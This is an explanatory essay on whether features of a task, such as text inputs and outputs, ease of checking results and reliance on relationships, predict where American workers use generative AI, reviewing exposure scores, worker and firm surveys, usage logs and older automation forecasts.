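# Does the structure of a task predict where AI is used at work?

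## The question and how an answer can be tested

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. American workers use it much more for some tasks than for others. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that about three in five workers who prepare research reports use it for that task, while none of those who drive trucks use it for driving. Economists and forecasters want to explain this pattern because that would help them predict where people will use AI next. The question covers only the use of AI, not its effects on employment and pay, which also depend on many other factors.

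People don't use AI for every task it could help with. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, and compared AI use for each task with an earlier estimate of whether AI could greatly speed it up. Based on the estimate alone, one would expect 27.8% of people who estimate project costs to use AI for it, and the same share of those who evaluate whether a project is feasible. The actual shares were 10.7% and 49.8%. Both are desk tasks, and the same person may well do both for the same project. Either something besides AI's ability explains the difference, or the estimate is wrong about at least one of the tasks. Bick and colleagues conjecture that AI could help estimate costs only after firms had opened up their internal data or reorganised the work.

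### Terms

A task is one activity within a job, and an occupation is everyone who holds the same kind of job. Most studies take their tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what people in each occupation do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counts 1,016 occupations in it. The release used in *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) has 18,797 task statements, nearly all with a rating of how important the task is to the occupation. O*NET also groups related statements into broader activities, 2,040 at the finest level and 332 at the next. Bick and colleagues call these activities tasks too, which is harmless as long as one remembers that a broad activity mixes easy and hard versions of the same thing.

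An exposure score estimates how far AI could speed up or perform a task, regardless of whether anyone uses AI for it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), an AI model judges whether a current AI agent would at least halve the time a task takes, at equal quality. The task counts as directly exposed if an agent with ordinary access to a browser and a workspace would be enough, and as exposed through applications if the agent would need extra software that is easy to imagine someone building. Eloundou and colleagues, who published the best-known scores in 2024, combined these categories in three ways. Their direct score (alpha) counts only tasks that a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, speeds up on its own. The middle score (beta) also counts tasks that need extra software, at half weight, and the broad score (zeta, or gamma in some papers) counts them at full weight. The expected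 27.8% in the puzzle comes from the broad score, with ratings that assume GPT-4, a model from 2023.

Uptake is actual use. The adoption rate of a task is the share of the workers doing it who use AI for it, so a rate of 10.7% for a task done by cost estimators means that roughly one in nine of them uses AI for it. Use may be automation, where AI does the task in place of a person, or assistance, where a person does it with AI's help. In an example from *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, an employee who has AI summarise a document she would otherwise have read is automating, while one who reads it and asks a chatbot questions along the way is getting assistance. Which label applies depends on how finely tasks are divided. If reading the document and deciding what to do about it count as one task, the summary is assistance, because she still makes the decision.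 Among employed Americans who used AI at least as much for work as for private purposes, 27% told Epoch AI that AI had replaced some of their existing tasks, and 21% said they had started doing new ones because of it.

A capability benchmark is a standard test of what AI systems can do, scored under controlled conditions. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) measures adoption and capability separately, using public chat data for adoption and test scenarios for capability. To build a scenario, an AI model takes several O*NET tasks from one occupation and writes a realistic request that involves all of them, along with the software calls needed to fulfil it. A benchmark result is firmer evidence than a rater's opinion, but the task tested is usually tidier than the one people do at work.

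### Three features of a task

Task structure means the features of a task that do not depend on any particular AI model, such as the form of its inputs and outputs. A chatbot can turn meeting notes into an email for the people who missed the meeting, because the notes and the email are both text. Unblocking a sink requires physical work that a chatbot can't do.

Verifiability is how easily and reliably somebody can judge a result right or wrong. A shop assistant who balances the till at closing time knows at once whether the cash agrees with the receipts, but the owner has no similar way to check whether a new slogan is good. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores each task on a scale from deterministic verification to contested professional judgement. It uses a separate scale for whether the task leaves behind a product that someone could grade without having watched the work.

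A task may also depend on a relationship, on physical presence or on a person who answers for the outcome. Telling an employee that she is losing her job takes a few sentences, which any chatbot could write, but the wording is the smallest part of the task. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* (2025) tests a similar feature, "social intelligence", as one of seven task characteristics that might predict AI use. The others include routine, creativity and decision making.

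Real tasks mix these features. Computer code is text, and a machine can often check it, so either feature could explain why programmers use AI heavily. A letter of condolence is also text, but it has no correct answer, and its value depends on who sends it. To find out which feature matters, researchers need tasks that have one feature without the others, or enough tasks to separate the effects of the features statistically.

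### Ways of observing use

The most direct method is to ask workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, the source for Bick and colleagues, about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer online in each wave. Those with jobs name their occupation, select which of its ten most important O*NET activities they perform (4.7 on average), and mark those for which they regularly use generative AI. The survey includes people who never use AI, which makes it possible to calculate an adoption rate. But respondents can report only the AI they notice. Someone whose email program finishes her sentences may not think of that as using AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound. The survey also omits activities outside the ten and doesn't measure how much of each activity workers do with AI.

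AI companies keep usage logs, which are records of conversations or automated requests, and sort them by task. These logs show researchers what people actually typed, on a far larger scale than any survey, but they leave out people who did not log in. Yin and Ogut (2026) stress in *Who Uses AI?* that users of one company's product are not a representative sample of the workforce either. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but 3.4% of American employment. A task can look popular in a log because the people who do it happen to like that product. The company usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it has to guess from the text what the work was for.

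Surveys can also ask firms about their AI use. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, a rotating survey of 1.2 million businesses, asks whether each has used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. A manager may know of systems that individual employees have never noticed. But a single yes covers a whole company and gives almost no information about tasks, although the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a supplement that breaks use down into 15 functions, such as marketing and customer service. In late 2025, about one in ten respondents answered that they did not know, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note.

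A newer source is the instructions that people write for AI agents, systems that carry out work in several steps. Lee and colleagues started from 3.8 million "skill files", written routines for agents to follow, that users had posted publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub. They filtered these to about 888,000 and measured how similar each was in meaning to every O*NET task statement. Writing a skill file takes some effort, so it is better evidence than a passing chat that someone meant to hand over a task. But the people who publish these files are an unusual group, mostly technically skilled early adopters. The files also don't show how often they are used, or whether their authors work in the occupations they resemble.

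### Scoring a prediction

Researchers test a view about AI uptake by turning it into a prediction and comparing the prediction with actual use. As an invented example, suppose someone ranks five occupations by how much their members will use AI, with 5 for the heaviest use, and a survey then shows the actual order.

| Occupation | Predicted rank | Actual rank | Best guess from the prediction | Miss |
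|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | 5 | 4.4 | +0.6 |
| Receptionist | 4 | 2 | 3.7 | −1.7 |
| Accountant | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Teacher | 2 | 3 | 2.3 | +0.7 |
| Bricklayer | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | −0.6 |

The correlation, r, measures how well the two orders agree. It runs from −1, when one order reverses the other, to 1, when they match. To calculate it, we subtract 3, the middle rank, from each occupation's predicted and actual ranks, multiply the two differences, and add up the products, which gives 4 − 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 7. Two identical orders would give 10, so r is 7/10, or 0.7.

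Variance explained, written R², is the square of r, here 0.49. Without a prediction, the best guess is 3 for every occupation, and the squared errors add up to 10. With the prediction, the best straight-line rule is to start at 3 and move 0.7 of the way towards the predicted rank, which gives the guesses in the table. Their squared errors add up to 5.1, so the prediction has removed 49% of the error. Receptionists account for 2.9 of the remaining 5.1, which shows that one badly misjudged occupation can cause most of the error in an otherwise decent prediction. Published studies mostly apply the same calculation to the share of workers using AI, and give larger occupations more weight.

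R² ignores the overall level of a prediction, so one that was double the true rate for every occupation would still have an R² of 1. It also applies only to the units used to calculate it. If 60% of accountants and 20% of receptionists use AI, a score that predicts both averages exactly still cannot identify which accountants use it. Survey data are also noisy enough that even a very good predictor will fall short of 1. The task adoption rates that Bick and colleagues measured in November 2025 correlate at only 0.73 to 0.76 with those from their other waves.

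### How much Americans use AI at work

In May 2026, 45.2% of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 answered yes to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", up from 33.3% in August 2024. The figures come from *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a series that Bick, Blandin and Deming keep up to date. Using data from the same project, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* that generative AI took up only 6.3% of all work hours that May.

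The Census Bureau got a higher figure in March 2026, when 55% of workers said they had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*). The most common was searching for information or technical help (37%), followed by writing and generating ideas (32% each), interpreting, translating or summarising (31%), and administrative tasks (27%). CBS News lists others, including data analysis (21%) and customer support (12%). These are shares of all workers, not of those who do each task, so the figure for customer support may be low only because most workers don't do any. Of those who had used AI, about a quarter had used it every day in the previous week and 30% had not used it at all that week.

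Other pollsters define AI use differently. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* tracker sorts employees by how often they use AI. *AI and Time at Work*, by Lazer, Uslu and colleagues at Northeastern University (2026), counts people as users if they use AI for work at least once a month. The Pew Research Center asked people how much of their work is done with AI.

| Who asked, and when | What counted as use | Share |
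|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues, May 2026 | Generative AI "for your job" | 45% of workers |
| Census Bureau, March 2026 | AI for any of 11 listed tasks | 55% of workers |
| Gallup, August 2026 | A few times a year or more | 53% of employees |
| Gallup, August 2026 | A few times a week or more | 32% of employees |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | At least monthly, for work | 45% of workers |
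| Pew Research Center, September 2025 | At least some of one's work | 21% of workers |
| Census Bureau, early May 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 20% of businesses |

Much of the spread comes from different thresholds for counting someone as a user, as Gallup's two rows show for a single set of respondents. Surveys that ask similar questions get similar answers. Daily use stood at 12% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, about 13% in the Census Bureau's March figures (a quarter of 55%), and 16% in Gallup's August 2026 survey. Surveys also define AI differently. The Census Bureau's examples included machine learning and voice recognition, while Bick and colleagues asked only about generative AI. A list of 11 tasks may also remind people of uses they would not think of when asked a yes-or-no question. Epoch AI changed a few phrases between its own polls,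 for instance from "past week" to "past 7 days", and warns in *Polling on AI usage* (2026) that such changes may affect the answers.

The clearest example of wording affecting survey results comes from the survey of firms. Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. In November it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the figure immediately rose to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Firms had already been using AI in marketing and administration, but had correctly left those uses out when answering the earlier question.

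Weighting can make an even bigger difference. Allen compares the Census Bureau's estimate that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with a survey of executives from the same season, which implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. Businesses with 250 or more employees are the heaviest adopters, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers, so the share of firms using AI differs widely from the share of workers at those firms. Allen adds that executives may now feel some pressure to report that they use AI. A comparison between two tasks is therefore safest within one survey, where both rates come from the same question.

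### Five views of what decides uptake

Forecasters can agree on all of these figures and still disagree about why people use AI for some tasks but not others. Some think people use AI where work begins and ends as text, because a chatbot can then do the whole task without anything around it having to change. Others expect people to hand over tasks whose results they can easily judge right or wrong. A third group thinks relationships, personal responsibility and a task's ties to the rest of a job keep AI out of work it could technically do. Another group expects AI use to depend mainly on how capable the systems are, with the structure of tasks mattering less each year as the systems improve. Many economists look first to what AI costs to set up and run, what the worker it would help or replace is paid, and what employers provide and permit.

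## The view that AI goes where work is text in and text out

A language model takes in text and gives back text. Much office work has the same form. An insurance clerk reads a letter and writes a reply, and a paralegal reads a contract and writes a summary. On this view, people take up AI soonest for such tasks because nothing around the task has to change. The clerk pastes in a letter she already has and sends the reply from her usual email account. To count its stock with AI, a warehouse has to put up cameras, connect them to the inventory system and train staff to shelve boxes with the labels facing out.

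The launch of ChatGPT is evidence for this. As Eloundou, Manning and colleagues point out in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), programmers could already use earlier versions of the underlying model, but use took off only when OpenAI added a chat window. The window made the model much easier to use, though it added little to what the model could do.

If the view is right, workers should use AI first for text tasks, then for tasks that need software built to bring the model its information, and last for physical tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave no dates for this sequence, though they expected adoption to be fastest where AI saved a lot of time.

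The "text in" condition is harder to meet than "text out". A cost estimate ends up as a page of text, but the prices behind it are in supplier files, old project folders and the estimator's memory. Until someone gathers them into a form the model can read, the task meets only the "text out" condition. This fits Bick and colleagues' conjecture about why so few estimators use AI.

### How the best-known score works

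Eloundou and colleagues turned the idea into a score with a written rubric, which a rater applies to one O*NET task at a time. The rater pictures a worker of average skill who has a laptop, the usual software for the job and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The rubric describes a model that can do many tasks that take text in and give text out, if the input fits into 2,000 words. The model knows nothing from the past year unless the input contains it. The rater decides whether this model would at least halve the time the task takes, with a result good enough that the person who receives it would not notice or care that AI had helped.

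| Label | When it applies | Examples in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model cannot halve the time, or the task needs a lot of human contact | Repairing equipment after an inspection |
| E1 | The model alone can halve the time | Translating a text, summarising a document of medium length, writing code |
| E2 | The model alone cannot, but software that is easy to imagine could | Searching a firm's own documents, prescribing antihistamines, negotiating a purchase |

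A fourth label, E3, covers tasks that need a system able to handle images. Eloundou and colleagues merge it into E2 in all their analyses. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of their estimates.

The rubric rates the negotiation example E2 because each party could write down its position and a model could propose a settlement. The score doesn't reflect the rubric's caveat that many people would first have to agree to work that way. The rule on human contact has the opposite effect, since it rates in-person demonstrations E0 whatever text they involve. The score therefore mostly measures whether a task's inputs and outputs can be text, and to a small extent whether the task depends on relationships.

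Here is an invented letting agent, who rents out flats for their owners and has ten equally weighted tasks. Three are E1: writing the advert, answering tenants' routine emails, and turning inspection notes into a report. Four are E2: setting the rent from recent local lettings, checking applicants' papers against the agency's rules, summarising a 40-page lease, and chasing late payments listed in the accounts. The last three, showing the flat, testing the smoke alarms and collecting the keys, are E0. Each of the three versions of the score is

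share of E1 tasks + δ × share of E2 tasks,

where δ is the credit for tasks that need extra software. The direct score (alpha) sets δ to 0 and gives 0.3. The middle score (beta) sets it to ½ and gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The broad score (zeta) sets it to 1 and gives 0.7.

Equal weights are rarely realistic. If the agent spends 60% of her hours on the three E0 tasks, 30% on the E2 tasks and 10% on the E1 tasks, the scores drop to 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4. Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O*NET marks as core twice the weight of the others, and they concede that some results look odd, such as a fairly high score for barbers. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) derives finer weights from O*NET's survey of how often workers do each task, counting "daily" as 260 times a year and "hourly or more" as 2,080. On average, an occupation's top three tasks take up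 about 31% of the work. The method must assume that every occurrence of a task lasts equally long, so it understates rare but lengthy work.

Eloundou and colleagues estimate that a language model alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks across the economy, and that software built around it would raise the share to between 47% and 56%. Human raters gave interpreters and translators the highest share of tasks that a language model alone could speed up this much, at 76.5%. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, motorcycle mechanics and roofers' helpers, had no exposed tasks.

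### Patents instead of opinions

The economist Michael Webb scored occupations using patent text instead of people's judgements. According to Epoch AI's review of the older literature, he extracted verb-noun pairs from AI patents and looked for similar pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. If many patents mention diagnosing a disease, a job whose tasks include diagnosing diseases scores high. He did the same with patents for software and for industrial robots, giving each occupation three separate scores.

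The method covers whatever inventors have tried to patent, whether or not it involves text, so it doesn't test the text view directly. Its robot score still provides some evidence. With other measures held constant, occupations that score high on robot patents score low on Eloundou and colleagues' measure of exposure to language models, as one would expect if language models and robots suit different work.

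### Different raters, different scores

In 2023, GPT-4 and people whom OpenAI had already employed to review its models' answers each applied the rubric. They agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was E1, but each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so labelling at random at that rate would produce about 75% agreement. The correlation was 0.22, which implies that GPT-4 gave the E1 label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1. Agreement was much better on the broad score (a correlation of 0.65) and on averages for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

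Newer models have made the problem worse. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three recent models the same rubric and tasks and found agreement as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the same study, the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranges from 14% to 51% depending on the model. The share of occupations rated high risk is 3% with one model and 51% with another. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rates them much lower.

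Northwestern University reports that the models differ in more than how generously they score tasks, because their rankings of the tasks barely correlate either. This weakens one defense of the scores, which is that a forecast of uptake needs only the right order of tasks, so a rater who is generous across the board does no harm.

The better reply is that the models disagree mainly about certain kinds of job. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gaps in supervisory jobs and in jobs that combine thinking with physical work, while the rubric gives stable results for purely physical or purely linguistic work. Models can rate a translator or a roofer consistently, but they disagree about someone like a ward sister, who writes rotas, calms relatives and checks drips. This helps the text view only partly, because its clearest predictions are about the pure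 cases and most jobs are mixed.

Eloundou and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared human ratings with GPT-4's. The two disagreed on tasks where several people would have to change their habits, such as meetings, tasks where rules or custom call for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling, and tasks that older software already does, such as making reservations. The difficulty in each case came from something other than whether the work is text, and the raters had to guess how much it should count, with little guidance in the rubric.

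Yin and colleagues also object that the procedure is circular, because the technology under study is used to measure its own reach. Human raters offer some protection against that, but Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that theirs came from a narrow range of occupations and often judged work they had never done.

### Desk work under another name

Rai (2026) argues in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* that the scores mostly capture something economists could already measure. Across 773 occupations, GPT-4's 2023 ratings correlate at 0.70 with an index of the cognitive ability a job demands and at −0.83 with an index of manual ability. The manual index alone therefore accounts for about 69% of the variation in the ratings. Another popular index, by Felten and colleagues, shows the same pattern even more strongly, but Webb's patent score hardly correlates with cognitive demands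 (0.13).

An advocate of the text view can accept these figures. Reading and writing happen at desks, so a score for language models should track desk work. Webb's score is different, but that doesn't make it better, since Rai adds that nobody has shown that it measures AI exposure either. Eloundou and colleagues also find differences among desk jobs. With other basic skills held constant, occupations that rely on writing and programming score higher, and those that rely on science and critical thinking score lower.

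But the criticism does limit what a good result can prove. Anyone can guess that programmers use AI more than bricklayers, so a score proves little by predicting it. A useful score has to separate one desk task from another, and this one gave 27.8% to both estimating a project's costs and judging its feasibility, although the share of workers who use AI is nearly five times as large for judging feasibility. Rai's test also concerns whole occupations, while much of what the rubric records is differences between tasks within an occupation, such as the letting agent's adverts and her viewings.

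### Scores from 2023 in 2026

Researchers and policy bodies still use the scores from 2023 as if they described current AI. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's middle score as its main measure, though it warns that the score doesn't record anyone's use of AI. Lund and colleagues trace a line of such studies and complain that they tend to leave out the original paper's cautions. The original paper covers one generation of models and an American list of tasks, and it does not forecast adoption.

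The three versions of the score age differently. The rubric treated web searches and documents longer than 2,000 words as needing extra software, but an ordinary chatbot now handles both. For the letting agent, that moves summarising the lease and comparing local rents from E2 to E1. Her direct score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and her middle score from 0.5 to 0.6, while her broad score stays at 0.7. The broad score should have aged best, because it changes only when AI can do tasks that raters had ruled out entirely.

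An old score also has an advantage over a new one because it was set before most workplace use of AI began, so comparing it with today's use is a fair test of a forecast. Someone who rates tasks in late 2026 already knows which ones people use AI for, and a model trained on recent text has that information too. Rerunning the old rubric with a newer model isn't a clean update either, because, as Yin and colleagues warn, the new rater's biases differ from the old one's.

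### Repairs

*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) adapts the method, lowering the threshold for exposure to a 25% time saving beyond what existing software provides and applying the ratings to tasks that British workers report doing in surveys. It finds that nearly all jobs had some exposure by 2023/24, but only a minority were heavily exposed.

The more ambitious fixes date from 2026. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) object that a rating model answers from memory, without giving evidence. They show how fragile such answers are by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the label of more than 20% of tasks.

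To fix this, they give the model evidence to read first. For each task, a search program picks out relevant passages from about 34,000 news articles and 19,000 research abstracts. The model also gets O*NET's description of the working conditions, such as how much of the job takes place face to face. The rubric now describes an AI agent of 2026 that can use a browser and office software. With the evidence, the model changed fewer than 1.6% of its labels when the temperature rose. Where the two methods disagreed, human and automatic judges preferred the label based on evidence in more than 72% of cases.

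Stable labels aren't necessarily correct, and news coverage may overstate what AI can do. Comparing the labels with actual use is a stronger test, and the new labels did only modestly better on it. Their correlation with Claude usage rose by 3.5%, 4% and 9.2% across three rating models.

*Who Counts as Exposed?*, by the same three researchers, has seven models rate each task. Each model splits the task into two to five steps, finds the one that takes up most of the time, and bases its label on that step, so a task doesn't count as exposed just because AI can speed up a minor part of it. The index combines the seven ratings, giving most weight to the models whose ratings best match Claude usage. Its ranking of tasks matches observed use better than the 2023 scores do, partly because its scale is finer. Adding the retrieved evidence mainly shifted the overall level of the ratings and did little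 to improve the ranking, so reading that evidence matters less for predicting uptake than the earlier paper suggested.

Fitting ratings to usage is difficult partly because only 7.6% of the matched tasks show any Claude use under Anthropic's measure, and a zero may mean that AI can't help, that people use a different product, or that too few people do the task. The measure also sets a task to zero if its 2023 middle score was below 0.5, however often people bring it to Claude, so some of the agreement between the 2023 scores and recorded use is built in. That can't easily explain the gains from retrieved evidence, though, because the labels made with evidence matched the 2023 scores slightly less well than those made without it. The choice of company also matters, since Yin and Ogut found that swapping one company's logs for another's, with everything else unchanged, altered an estimate of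 AI's effect on employment by a factor of 1.9.

The most useful result in *Who Counts as Exposed?* is that its comparison with the 2023 scores depends on δ, the credit for software that nobody has built yet. The new index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when δ is ½, and more when δ is 0. The choice of δ can also change how two jobs rank. The letting agent's score is 0.3 + 0.4δ, while a job with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks scores 0.5 whatever δ is. The letting agent therefore looks less exposed than the person in the second job if δ is 0, equally exposed if it is ½, and more exposed if it is 1.

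*Who Counts as Exposed?* concludes that no data can settle the choice of δ. That is true if the question is who should be called exposed. But someone forecasting uptake can try several values of δ and keep the one that best matches what people later do. The best value would probably rise as firms build the missing software, which is what the text view predicts.

### The record of an older forecast

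Predictions of this kind existed before language models. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two Oxford researchers, published the most famous one in 2013. According to Epoch AI's review, they asked AI researchers whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated in the near future. They then fitted a statistical model that linked the answers to nine skills in O*NET, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The nine skills represented three things that computers did badly: perceiving and handling objects, creativity, and social intelligence. About 47% of American jobs were in occupations with a probability above 70%, their threshold for high risk. Arntz and colleagues replied in 2016 that automation affects single tasks more than whole jobs, and a calculation on that basis put the high-risk share at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

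*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, examined employment changes in 70 of these occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate group, and it rose by 8% in the low-risk group. The forecast was right about the low-risk group, but results varied widely within each group. Among high-risk jobs, employment fell by 51% for telemarketers and rose by 131% for fashion and other models. The averages count every occupation equally, so leaving out models alone would take the high-risk figure from −3% to about −6%. Broady and colleagues caution that the pandemic and shifts in demand also affected these numbers, and that none of them shows that automation caused a loss.

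Employment is an indirect check on a forecast about technology. The same tables include a more direct one, a score based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The score runs from near 0 to about 0.5 and combines how much of an occupation's work people bring to Copilot with how well Copilot handles it.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Copilot score | Employment, 2019–24 |
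|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Cement masons | 0.94 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | −1% |
| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |

Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as more likely to be automated tend to use AI less. The high-risk group has an average Copilot score of 0.17, the moderate group 0.21 and the low-risk group 0.29. The comparison is a little unfair, since Frey and Osborne were considering robots and all other computers, and people can give a chatbot little except text. The 70 occupations also come from the two ends of the Copilot ranking, which exaggerates the contrast. Still, the amount of reading and writing in these jobs would have predicted chatbot use better than the probabilities did. Frey and Osborne judged jobs by what the computers of their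 day did badly, but software became able to write press releases before robots could lay roofs.

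## The view that AI goes where results can be checked

Frey and Osborne asked which skills computers lacked, whereas Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, bases his forecast on how programs acquire their skills. In *Verifiability*, a November 2025 blog post, he writes that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could write down the steps, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. Developers of today's AI set an objective instead of writing down the steps, and a training procedure searches for a neural network that does well on it. Karpathy therefore thinks the best predictor now is whether someone, or better still a program, can judge the result right or wrong.

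### Why a score helps training

The argument rests on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. According to Karpathy, the model must be able to start over, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each. Matching a month's invoices to bank payments meets all three requirements, because the files reset instantly, an attempt takes seconds, and the totals either agree or don't. A negotiation with a supplier meets none of them, because nobody can rerun it, it may last weeks, and no program can check whether better terms were available.

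A model may still learn to negotiate by imitating human examples or as a side effect of learning something else, but Karpathy expects these routes to be weaker. He therefore expects rapid progress on mathematics, code and anything that resembles a puzzle, and slower progress on work that needs strategy, creativity or knowledge of a particular situation.

The AI researcher Jason Wei had made a similar case in July 2025. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank answers as well as pass or fail them. He believes that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties.

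His evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that virtually all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so there are almost no benchmarks without them to compare with. The mechanism is better support for the rule. A model that gets a clear signal from every attempt learns more per attempt, and it can make more attempts.

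Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. With an answer key, a marker can check a competition problem at a glance, and with good test cases, a programmer doesn't have to read someone else's code line by line. Such preparation helps less with other tasks. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing one takes only a moment.

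Whether a task's results can be checked may depend partly on spending, unlike whether the task requires manual work. If AI companies can pay to make tasks checkable, they will do so where the work is worth most, and some of the apparent effect of task structure will come from the value of the work.

### Checking in training and checking on the job

Karpathy and Wei write about what AI can learn. A forecast of uptake also has to consider whether the person who receives a result can check it. A distinction in Kim's *rethinking verifiability* shows why this is a separate question. Some problems come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests. For others, such as competition mathematics, the trainers hold the answers to a set of similar problems. Those answers help to train the model, but they don't help someone who later brings a new problem to check the result.

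The two kinds of checking can occur together or apart, as these invented tasks show.

| Task | Can a program score it in training? | Can the user check it on the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching invoices to payments | Yes, the totals must agree | Yes, in a minute |
| Predicting which borrowers will miss payments | Yes, from old loans | No, only time will tell |
| Rewording a blunt email | Hardly, since people differ over tone | Yes, by reading it |
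| Advising on whether to merge two departments | No | No |

Checking on the job matters because it decides how many mistakes a user can put up with. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. AI drafts it in 2 minutes, the worker checks the draft in c minutes, and if she finds it wrong she does the task by hand after all. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected time is

2 + c + 60 × (1 − p).

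If checking takes 5 minutes, an AI that is right 70% of the time cuts an hour-long task to 25 minutes on average, and it would save time even if it were right only 12% of the time. If checking takes 50 minutes, the same AI lengthens the task to 70 minutes on average, and it would have to be right 87% of the time to break even.

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable for tasks where checking an answer is far easier than producing one. Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, puts coding, mathematics and web search in this group, because a user can run the code, pass the proof to a proof-checking program or click on the link. The web example is weaker than it looks, because a click shows that the page exists, but the user has to read it to see whether it supports the answer.

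Workers' reported uses of AI match what they can check on the job more closely than what can be scored in training. Writing and generating ideas rank near the top of the uses in the Census Bureau's survey. No program can reliably score an idea, but someone who asks for ten can reject nine at a glance. But most office workers write and come up with ideas, so the survey doesn't show that ease of checking is why they use AI for these tasks.

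The cost estimators are harder for this view to explain. A cost estimate seems easier to check than a judgment of feasibility, because the final bill will show how far off the estimate was, while people can keep arguing about whether a project was feasible. Yet workers use AI far more for judging feasibility. An advocate can reply that the bill arrives too late to help the estimator, who has to commit to a figure now, while someone weighing up a project can read the AI's list of obstacles and see at once which of them apply. The reply is plausible, but it makes the user's own check the predictor instead of scoring in training.

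People also think they can check things that they can't. Wei's example is a website like Instagram, which he thinks any layperson can quickly see is working. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. The essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that almost any product, studied closely, has flaws that make the buyer's life worse, and that these flaws persist because buyers don't notice them when they choose. Unnoticed flaws make products worse but don't put buyers off, so whether people believe they can check a result matters more for forecasting uptake than whether they really can.

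Production engineers keep live computer services running. Like programmers, they work mostly with text and code, but their results are harder to check. Programmers can see whether code compiles and passes its tests, whereas whether a change to a live service was right depends on several things at once, and on time, and engineers usually find out through an incident. *a world model for operations* (dajobe, 2026) argues from experience in the job that language models have not taken over this work as they have coding. This is one engineer's judgement, without usage figures, but comparing the two jobs could help separate the checking view from the text view.

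### An early rubric

Several years before ChatGPT, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (*What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, 2018) scored 2,069 O*NET work activities on how well they suited machine learning, the methods by which programs improve with experience. Workers on a crowdsourcing website rated each activity against 23 statements, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

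One of the criteria comes close to Karpathy's. A machine can learn an activity only if someone can measure both the actions and their results well enough for it to link them. A footnote connects this to reinforcement learning and gives the example of a DeepMind system, scored on temperature and the electricity bill, that cut a data centre's cooling costs by 40%.

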